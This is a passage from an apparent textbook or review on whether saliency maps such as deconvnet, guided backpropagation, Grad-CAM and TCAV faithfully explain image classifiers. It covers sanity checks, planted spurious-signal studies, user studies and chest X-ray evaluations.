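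Nie and colleagues tested class-sensitivity on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they computed maps for two random classes and measured the distance between the two maps. On average, the distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, in both a trained and an untrained VGG-16. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

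The small distances show that the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation hardly depend on the class. Saliency maps for different classes can be far apart without showing the evidence for either class. Their distances were also large in the untrained network, where the classes have no meaning, because two noisy pictures are far apart even if neither contains any information.

The same caution applies to an experiment in which Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed significantly, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

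This is a striking failure for both methods, since the network's answer had changed completely. But the saliency map may have changed for some reason other than the change of class. Smilkov and colleagues had found that derivatives can fluctuate strongly under faint noise even when the classification stays correct. Adding random noise of the same strength to the panda, without changing its label, would have been a useful comparison.

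### What training changes

The formula assumes random filters, so it doesn't apply directly to a trained network. Nie and colleagues argue that training turns the full copy of the image into a partial one. The first layer of a trained network consists largely of edge detectors, which are mostly inactive on smooth patches, so guided backpropagation leaves those patches out. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The picture then shows the parts of the image that activated the convolutional layers, whichever class the user chose.

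They supported this by combining trained and random layers in VGG-16. As they loaded trained weights into more of the convolutional layers, starting from the input, the guided backpropagation picture lost more of its background. Once every layer up to the first layer of the last convolutional block had trained weights, loading the rest made almost no difference to the picture. Even the fully connected layers, which combine the features into class scores, could keep random weights.

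In another version, they loaded all the trained weights except those of one layer, which stayed random. When this was the first layer, the picture became blurry. When it was a layer in the middle of the network, the picture was sharp but kept much of the background. These pictures therefore depend on what the network has learned, but mainly in its earlier layers.

Nie and colleagues also tried to explain why the fully connected layers have so little influence. They argue that every unit in the first fully connected layer gives nearly the same picture. If so, any sum of these pictures with positive weights also looks nearly the same. As evidence, they found that the weights of two randomly chosen units had almost the same distribution. This is weak support, because two units can have the same distribution of weights attached to quite different features. The experiment with partly trained networks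 is more convincing.

Discarding negative signals prevents the common part of the pictures from cancelling. Suppose one unit's picture is (5, 4) and another's is (4, 5). Class a gives them weights of 1 and −1, while class b gives them −1 and 1.

| | Class a | Class b |
|---|---|---|
| Negative weights kept | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Negative weights set to zero | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |

The negative weights cancel the part that the two pictures share and leave only the difference between the classes, so without these weights the pictures look almost alike. In the four-pixel network, however, the guided backpropagation picture changes with the class, from (1, −1, −2, 2) to (3, −3, 0, 0) on input A. That network has only two features, and they are active in different places, so their pictures don't overlap.

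### Signals that converge on the way back

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested the deconvnet and seven other methods that change the rules of backpropagation, using 200 images per network on networks that included VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation were among the methods that scored close to 1. The methods that responded to the class scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

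They then replaced the signal at a late layer with random numbers, sent it back through the network, and repeated this with different random numbers. They measured how similar the two signals became using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signals point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For almost all the methods with modified rules, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 on the way back, so two unrelated starting signals produced nearly the same picture.

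Sixt and colleagues proved that some of these methods must produce nearly the same picture for every class if the network is deep enough. Their theorem covers a version of LRP that passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of the same output.

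For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its signal to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in the layer below.

| Layers passed | Signal that started as (1, 0) | Signal that started as (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers, it hardly matters which unit the signal came from. The final layers have almost no effect on the map, even though they determine the class.

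The theorem does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, because both use the network's negative weights and then set negative signals to zero. Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for these two methods. A calculation for very wide layers with random weights shows that the deconvnet's rule also makes signals more similar. Two unrelated signals have a cosine similarity of 0. Setting their negative values to zero raises it to 0.32, because both then contain only positive values and zeros. Passing them through another random layer and zeroing the negative values again raises it to 0.49, and after ten such steps it reaches 0.87.

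*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents a more recent theory that covers guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP. It claims that this theory needs milder assumptions than earlier accounts.

These findings also qualify LRP's success in the 2015 comparison. LRP's basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input in networks built from ReLUs, max pooling and weighted sums, so it does not converge in this way. But the version that treats positive and negative contributions separately converges at its most common settings. When it counted only positive contributions, its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of both animals were nearly identical.

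Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why few people had noticed. Nobody knows what the correct map should look like, so it is easy to blame the network for an odd one. The usual test photographs also contain only one kind of object, and a map that ignores the class can still mark that object. Finally, a map that ignores the later layers may still be good enough for some applications. In brain scans, for example, local low-level features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease.

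### Random weights and shuffled labels

If a saliency method reflects what a network has learned, its map should change when the network's weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on a trained Inception v3 network, randomizing its weights in 17 stages from the output layer back to the input. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomized, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps appeared to stay the same no matter how many layers were randomized. The researchers also compared guided backpropagation maps of a child's hand X-ray from trained and untrained Inception v4 networks, and could hardly tell the maps apart.

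Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible through several more stages of randomisation. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, which puts the bird back into the map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by multiplying images by random numbers in place of a gradient.

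In another test, which used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing pictures), Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit and could be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

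Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet or a sliding grey square. They included Fong and Vedaldi's mask-search method, which is related to occlusion but works differently. Sixt and colleagues later ran the randomisation test on the deconvnet, and it also failed. They did not test occlusion, but they pointed out that it treats the network as a black box, so a faulty backward rule cannot affect it. An occlusion map consists of differences between the network's outputs, so it changes whenever new weights change those differences.

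Guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network's weights. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used, which kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. With their own version, the maps changed. This agrees with what Nie and colleagues found in partly trained networks, where the picture depended on the early layers but hardly at all on the late ones. It is unclear whether the bug also affected the X-ray comparison.

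### Tasks that guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail the randomisation test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network still represents the digit reasonably well, its map will highlight the digit, as will a correct map for the trained network, so the two maps can be similar even if the method works.

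They proposed averaging over different tasks. Let S(x; M) be the map of image x for network M, let M_t be a network trained on task t, and let M′ be an untrained one. The effect of training on the map is then

Σ over t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x),

where P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. They designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from the map of an untrained network:

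- In half of the MNIST pictures, they deleted the lower half of the digit, and the network had to recognise which pictures were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST picture. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and a ResNet-18 network learned the task with about 77% accuracy.

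On the incomplete digits, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. On the other two tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. For the espresso and the baboon, the maps of the trained network focused on the espresso, while those of an untrained network marked both halves.

These results refute the idea that training never affects guided backpropagation maps. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, and they changed the task the network had learned, not the class being explained. If the baboon is irrelevant to the task, the network may learn convolutional features that respond little to it, and guided backpropagation would then leave it out for every class. This would fit Nie and colleagues' account of trained networks.

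Their test is also easy to pass, because a method only needs to respond to training on some of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld warn that this condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Noise that passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does worse than gradient maps in tests that randomize the network's weights. Yet it did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image and measured how far the network's output fell. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Some versions of LRP, which most of the researchers had helped to introduce, show the same contradiction.

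Part of the explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that returned random pictures without looking at the network would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks contain a lot of noise, and the test can't separate the effect of that noise from the effect of changing the weights.

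The test also changes the network less than it seems to. It works down from the output and leaves the early layers intact, so strongly active units there remain so, and they probably still affect the output more than weakly active ones. For example, one group of units might have activations ten times as high as another group of the same size. If both groups have random weights and the stronger one raises the next unit's input, the weaker one has only about a 3% chance of raising it by at least as much. A correct map should therefore keep some of its structure.

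Networks with shortcuts change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed that layer, so the class scores stayed strongly related to the original ones and an accurate map should hardly change either.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that do respond. They don't dispute that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. Their objections also don't explain why guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for different classes in a single trained network, because that comparison doesn't change the weights.

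Guided backpropagation can do well in the blurring test even if its maps hardly change with the class. When a photograph contains one main object, a map that highlights the object marks regions whose removal lowers the score of the correct class, even if the map would look the same for any other class. Hooker and colleagues, who retrained networks after removing pixels, found that guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. Its usefulness for finding important regions therefore depends on the test.

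### What is left of the deconvnet

Neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation should be used to explain why a network chose one class over another. The evidence includes comparisons on 10,000 photographs by Nie and colleagues, tests on several networks by Sixt and colleagues, and a theory that explains both sets of results. Neither reply to Adebayo and colleagues overturns this conclusion.

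This insensitivity to class also affects Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the tiger cat example, almost all the information about the class came from Grad-CAM. The stripes may have appeared because they are clear edges in the highlighted region, so the picture is not evidence that the network used them to recognise the cat.

Zeiler and Fergus projected single features rather than class scores, so their claim was different and is better supported. They found each feature's strongest activations with ordinary forward passes. If a feature's nine strongest activations all come from dogs' faces, that is a fact about the network, even if the projections merely redraw the faces. A unit in an early layer also responds to only a small patch of the image, which limits what its projection can show.

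The occlusion tests with the grey square, which confirmed where the projected patterns lay, add some support to the view that the projections do more than redraw the image. In the car photograph, the projection showed the text. A method that only redrew the image would also have shown the wheel, unless the wheel lay outside the part of the image that the unit could respond to.

The layer-5 feature that appeared to respond to grass needs more caution. Its projections left out the foreground objects, which suggests they were more than copies of the photographs. But grass is full of fine edges, which these methods tend to preserve whatever feature the user chooses. Covering the grass and measuring the feature's activity would show whether it responds to grass, but Zeiler and Fergus did not report that test for this feature.

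### Checking a projection before using it

In the combined procedure, the projection should now only suggest a pattern to test. An untrained network can produce a sharp picture, so sharpness cannot confirm that a feature detects the pattern shown. It is also not enough for the projection and the occlusion map to highlight the same object, because a copy of the photograph would show that object too.

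Three checks can reveal when a projection mainly reflects the photograph:

1. Project another active feature from the same layer and position. If the two pictures look alike, the projection contains little information about the chosen feature.
2. Give the layers below the feature random weights and repeat the projection. Any detail that remains does not depend on what those layers learned.
3. Change the suspected pattern in the image without changing its overall brightness, and measure the feature's activity again.

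The first two checks take little computation, but passing them shows only that the picture depends on the feature and the weights. Like the earlier pixel swap on input A, the third check tests the proposed pattern itself, regardless of how clear the picture looks.

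## Whether fuller explanations help people find a network's faults (2018–2026)

A picture that passes those checks depends on the network, but it may still do little to help the person using it. Someone can look at a map that clearly marks a fault and still approve the network. Researchers have therefore tested separately whether maps reveal known faults and whether people who see the maps judge networks better.

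### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Researchers plant a fault in a network to be certain that it exists. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training images against a sky background and every dog against a bamboo forest. The convolutional network they trained on these images could tell pictures of sky from pictures of bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animals were present, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

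They computed maps for 190 images with 15 methods and used SSIM, a measure of image similarity, to compare each map with two targets. The first target puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The second weights the first by the same method's map of the background without the animal. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Background-only target | Target weighted by the method's own map |
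|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on the weighted target, and the researchers concluded that the maps do identify the planted background.

The scores are weaker evidence than they look. The weighted target comes from the method under test, so a high score mainly means that adding the animal hardly changed the map. VarGrad had the best score on that target and nearly the worst on the other. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation scored about as well as the gradient, although their maps largely reproduce the photograph and would show bamboo stems whether or not the network relied on them. A fair test also needs maps of the same images from a network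 that does not rely on the background.

The maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the birds and dogs and trained a network on the altered data. For each swapped image, they compared its map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. This is not surprising, because a wrong label does not change where the animal is in the image.

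### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing comparison and asked the harder question of whether an engineer could use a map to find a fault she did not know about. They imagined that she receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

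They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each collection, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To measure directly whether the network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network did not assign to that class and counted how often the answer changed to that class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

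The table gives the SSIM scores for the hand X-rays with the tag, where the task was to estimate bone age. The researchers treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on images with the tag, against a target that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
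| Normal network on images with the tag, against the same target | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against normal network, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag is in the image, the faulty network's maps mark it. But the normal network's maps also resemble the target, even though adding the tag hardly ever changes that network's answer. For the gradient, the difference between the two networks is only 0.09. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the target (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71). A tag that appears bright in a map is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

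Guided backpropagation's maps came closest to the target for the faulty network, but its maps for the faulty and normal networks were also the most alike. Someone using it would be likely to notice the fault in the faulty network but also to suspect it in the normal one.

The last row of the table represents the engineer's situation, since she inspects ordinary images that have no tag. The researchers concluded that the maps do not reveal the fault in this case. The gradient-based maps of the two networks do differ, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39, but the differences can't reveal a tag that isn't in the image, and two normal networks might differ just as much. The engineer also has no normal network to compare hers with.

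In the four-pixel network, a map can miss a signal that is absent from the input. Suppose the planted signal for class 2 is a falling edge in the left pair, and the engineer looks at the input (0, 1, 0, 3), which has a rising edge there. Filter f is inactive, so F is 0, G is 3 and class 2 scores −3. The gradient for class 2 is (0, 0, 1, −1), so the left pair is dark in the map. Changing the left pair to (1, 0) raises the score from −3 to 0, but the map doesn't show this because the gradient through an inactive filter is zero.

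In a larger network, some trace of the signal may remain, like the bright corner Birchfield found in maps of images without the white square. Even then, someone would have to ask why the map was bright over an empty corner.

None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A map can be bright across a blurred background without showing whether the network responded to the blur or to something else there. The 2022 study cites a real fault of this kind in a network for detecting hip fractures, which relied on the type of scanner, a feature with no location in the image.

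The researchers advise using attribution maps only to check a suspicion about a visible signal. The image must contain the signal, and the map must be for the class that the signal is supposed to indicate. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the signal in advance, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation in such cases.

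### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

A working medical network has no deliberately planted faults to find, so researchers often compare its maps with the places where radiologists see disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods. All eight failed at least one of the study's criteria and located abnormalities less well than networks trained specifically to find them. Most were also less repeatable and reproducible than those networks. The researchers recommend using a detection or segmentation network for locating disease.

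*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) is a larger and more recent comparison that includes a benchmark for human performance. The researchers trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. They counted a Grad-CAM map as a hit if its brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had marked for a finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

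| Images | Marked findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% | |
| Stanford | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% | |
| Stanford, findings that other radiologists also located | 520 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% | |

The radiologists in the last column marked the most representative point of each finding, and about one time in nine that point fell outside the outline other radiologists had drawn. A score of 100% is therefore not a realistic target, but both networks' maps were still far less accurate than the radiologists.

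A low hit rate may mean that the network used the diseased tissue and the map is wrong. It may also mean that the network relied on something else, such as a tag, and the map correctly missed the tissue, revealing a fault in the network. Overlap with an outline cannot distinguish these two cases, but other evidence can help.

DenseNet-121 averages each of its final feature maps over a 10-by-10 grid and then takes a weighted sum. Before negative values are set to zero, its Grad-CAM map is the same calculation without the averaging, apart from a constant scale. If M_c is this map for class c, z_c the class score, b_c a constant and HW the number of grid positions, then

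Σ M_c = HW × (z_c − b_c).

The map therefore can't be wrong about which grid positions contributed to the score, but it can be too coarse. On the 320-pixel images, each grid position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels and responds to an even larger area. This may partly explain why the map found an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the NIH but pleural thickening, which can be a thin band along the edge of the lung, in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

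Some of the misses were probably caused by the network rather than the saliency method. If the network did not detect a finding, its map would not be expected to mark the right place. The hit rate was 68.7% for the Stanford findings that DenseNet-121 detected, compared with 54.1% for all findings.

For the vision transformer, the map is more likely to be at fault. Chapagai and colleagues also applied LIME, which hides random sets of segments and fits a simple model to the results, and their version of SHAP, which averages gradients over paths from many reference images. They measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.62, but their correlations with Grad-CAM were only 0.08 to 0.22. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also did worse on the Stanford findings it detected (15.1%) than on all findings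 (36.8%), although one would expect a good map to do better on the detected ones.

An occlusion test can give more direct evidence. If replacing the outlined tissue with each of several different fills sharply lowers the score, the network uses that tissue, and a map that leaves it dark is wrong. If the score hardly changes, the network may be relying on something else, or on a second sign of the disease elsewhere in the image.

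Other researchers have used radiologists' eye movements instead of outlines. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' gaze best when they weighted all the possible findings equally, and so did not explain any particular answer. It suggests that this is because radiologists look for every abnormality, including those that are not there. By one measure, a network's map matched a radiologist's gaze almost as well as another radiologist's gaze did, but by another, the radiologists agreed with each other much better.

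### What people do with the maps

Maps that mark a fault are useful only if people act on them. In the Grad-CAM experiments, crowd workers could tell which of two networks was more reliable, but they were comparing the networks side by side. Someone who has to approve a single network can't make that comparison.

The 2020 study of planted backgrounds included an experiment of this kind with 54 people, who acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each network, they saw photographs of four dog breeds with the network's predictions and maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

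| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants who saw maps of the network with planted backgrounds said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the network. Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly and overwhelmingly gave its predictions as the reason. They could see without a map that it gave dogs the wrong names.

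These ratings all come from people who saw maps, so they cannot show how people would have rated the networks without maps. The 2022 study included a control group that saw only the predictions. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible planted signals and did not warn the others.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, ranked by a technique called influence functions. Another group saw TCAV results, which measure how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

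| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty network. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it.

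The SmoothGrad maps were still of some use. People who saw them rated the faulty network one point below the normal one, with or without a warning. People who saw only the predictions rated both networks 4 without a warning and, oddly, preferred the faulty network when warned. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from releasing the faulty network. The medians are also coarse, because they are whole numbers and the 200 participants were spread over 16 conditions.

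The group that saw influential training images gave every network a 3. This explanation also made people less willing to recommend a normal network, so to show that an explanation helps, it must widen the gap between the normal and faulty networks' ratings, not just lower the faulty one's.

In other experiments, people had to predict what a network would do. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed participants maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the maps improved people's understanding of the network's behaviour but were of limited use for predicting its answers to new images. The 2022 study also cites a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar images from the training set did.

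People may also misread a map because they don't know which comparison it explains. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a husky's fur. The fur may explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but not why it classified the animal as a dog rather than a cat. A person who has the wrong comparison in mind could reject a good network or trust a bad one.

Experiments with doctors need another kind of control, since any map might make a prediction look more scientific. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists, two of them still in training, looked for a collapsed lung in 160 X-rays. They answered once after seeing the image and the network's prediction, and again after seeing a map. Seventy of the maps came from Grad-CAM and 70 from a method based on the attention inside a transformer.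 Ten were drawn from the correct outlines, and ten were random patterns that served as the control.

The artificial maps show how much a perfect map could help, and the random ones show how people respond to a map with no information. Three readers and ten maps of each artificial kind are too few to measure either effect precisely, but the design would work well in a larger experiment. Eshghi and colleagues note that researchers still measure people's trust in maps in different ways, which makes results hard to compare.

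### Showing the pattern as well as the place

When an explanation shows only which part of an image affected a network's output, people often have to guess what the network detected there. A deconvnet also shows the detected pattern, but its picture is unreliable because it alters the backward pass. Other methods show the pattern without that alteration.

To test for a hospital tag with TCAV, the user collects pictures that contain such tags and others that don't. The method records the activations of a hidden layer for both sets and finds the direction in that layer that separates them. Then, for each image of a class, it computes the derivative of the class score along that direction. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this derivative is positive.

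The four-pixel network's hidden layer consists of F and G. Suppose pictures with and without a rising edge differ only in G, so that the direction for "rising edge" is (0, 1). Moving in that direction raises class 1 (F + 2G) at a rate of 2 and lowers class 2 (3F − G) at a rate of 1. The TCAV score for a rising edge is therefore 100% for class 1 and 0% for class 2. These scores show the direction of a named pattern's effect on each class, but not where the pattern is in any image.

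In the 2022 study, TCAV detected the faulty networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not their reliance on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps did. However, it detected the faults only when the researchers tested for the right concept. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. TCAV therefore has the same weakness as the maps when nobody suspects the signal.

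Another approach keeps the location and makes a separate map for each hidden feature. It has three steps:

1. Calculate how much each feature in a chosen layer contributed to the class score.
2. Pass each large contribution back to the pixels on its own, for example with gradient times input.
3. Show the map next to the pattern that the feature responds to, using the image patches that excite it most or an image made by activation maximisation.

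For class 2 on input A = (2, 1, 0, 3), the steps give the following.

| Feature | Pattern | Contribution to class 2 | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Falling edge | 3 | (6, −3, 0, 0) |
| G | Rising edge | −3 | (0, 0, 0, −3) |
| Both | | 0 | (6, −3, 0, −3) |

The combined map in the last row is hard to read because one of its two pixels with the value −3 belongs to an edge that supports class 2 and the other to an edge that opposes it. The separate maps show that a falling edge on the left added 3 points and a rising edge on the right subtracted them. They also show opposing evidence, which a deconvnet would delete.

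The separate maps have the same faults as the method that produces them. For example, gradient times input gives the third pixel a score of 0. In a large network, the patches that excite a feature can also be hard to interpret, as with Zeiler and Fergus's grass feature. Making a map of the feature for each patch would help show which part the patches share, but a person still has to name the pattern and may name it wrongly.

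The user study gives some evidence that information about the pattern helps. Among people who had been warned, those who saw TCAV results rated the faulty network lower than those who saw SmoothGrad maps. However, the TCAV group saw scores for named concepts, while the SmoothGrad group had to recognise the signal in a picture, so the difference may come from the name rather than the pattern. The study did not test separate maps for each feature, so it does not show how much a picture of the pattern adds to a location. A future study could test this by giving two groups the same locations and showing the patterns to only one of them.

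### Different networks with the same map

Even an exactly calculated map may not show how the network will behave. Suppose, for example, that the input is a single pixel with the value 2 and the baseline is 0. One network returns the pixel's value x, and another returns 3x − 4 × max(x − 1, 0).

| Pixel value | 0 (baseline) | 1 | 2 (the image) | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of network P | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
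| Score of network Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give the pixel an attribution of 2 in both networks. Both methods are complete, so the only pixel must receive the whole change in the score. Yet brightening the pixel from 2 to 3 raises the score of P and lowers the score of Q. If P and Q are equally likely, someone who sees only the map can do no better than chance at predicting whether brightening the pixel will raise or lower the score.

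The problem remains with more pixels. If a network adds up functions like these, one for each pixel, both methods assign each pixel the change in its own function, and each pixel could still belong to either type. Two networks can therefore have identical maps for an image and respond in opposite ways to a change in any of its pixels.

The plain gradient does distinguish P from Q at x = 2, where it is 1 for P and −1 for Q. But it describes only how the output responds to very small changes in x. A third network could have the same slope as P at x = 2 and turn downwards at x = 2.5, and the gradient at x = 2 would not show this.

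This argument concerns what a map can guarantee. Maps of trained networks may still be better than guesses, since trained networks may behave more regularly than Q. But relying on that regularity means assuming something about the network that the map itself gives no evidence for.

Testing the behaviour directly avoids the problem. A single forward pass through each network, with a pixel value of 3, answers the question however complicated the network is. The 2022 study used the same approach, without any maps, to decide which of its networks were faulty.

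Direct tests are also limited, because a user has to think of a change before testing it, and the result holds only for that change and for images like those in the test. The engineer could prove that the network relies on the tag by counting changed answers, but only if she had already thought to test the tag.

### Warnings of errors at a new hospital

Hospitals face this problem when they adopt a network trained on another hospital's images. They need a warning when a particular answer is probably wrong, but they often have no labels to check it against. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps could give such a warning, using 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks.

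They concentrated on cases where a network reported a finding, of which between 47% and 66% were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital. For each one, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers).

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 96% of the map's total, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. If plausible maps accompany correct answers, E should be higher for true findings than for false alarms.

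The researchers compared E with the network's confidence, which they measured by how far its output exceeded the threshold for reporting a finding. For DenseNet-121, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen true finding ranks above a randomly chosen false alarm. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Images | Ranked by confidence | Ranked by E |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 |
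| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

For the vision transformer, E scored between 0.522 and 0.536. Confidence was a modest guide to errors, but E was usually little better than chance. The researchers explain that confident false alarms, like true findings, come from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest in both cases.

In Hanoi, E contained some information about DenseNet-121's errors, but a hospital could not have used it safely. The researchers had combined E with two measures of confidence and fitted the combination to NIH data, where, at equal confidence, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. This relationship was reversed in Hanoi, so adding E gave worse results than the confidence measures alone. Refitting the combination with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction but brought no clear improvement.

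In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence scores reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by E slightly increased the share of false alarms, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Much of the apparent reversal between hospitals probably came from their different mixes of diseases. Each finding has its own typical concentration and false-alarm rate, so a different mix changes the overall relationship between the two. Within single findings, E was close to chance for DenseNet-121 at both the NIH and Hanoi.

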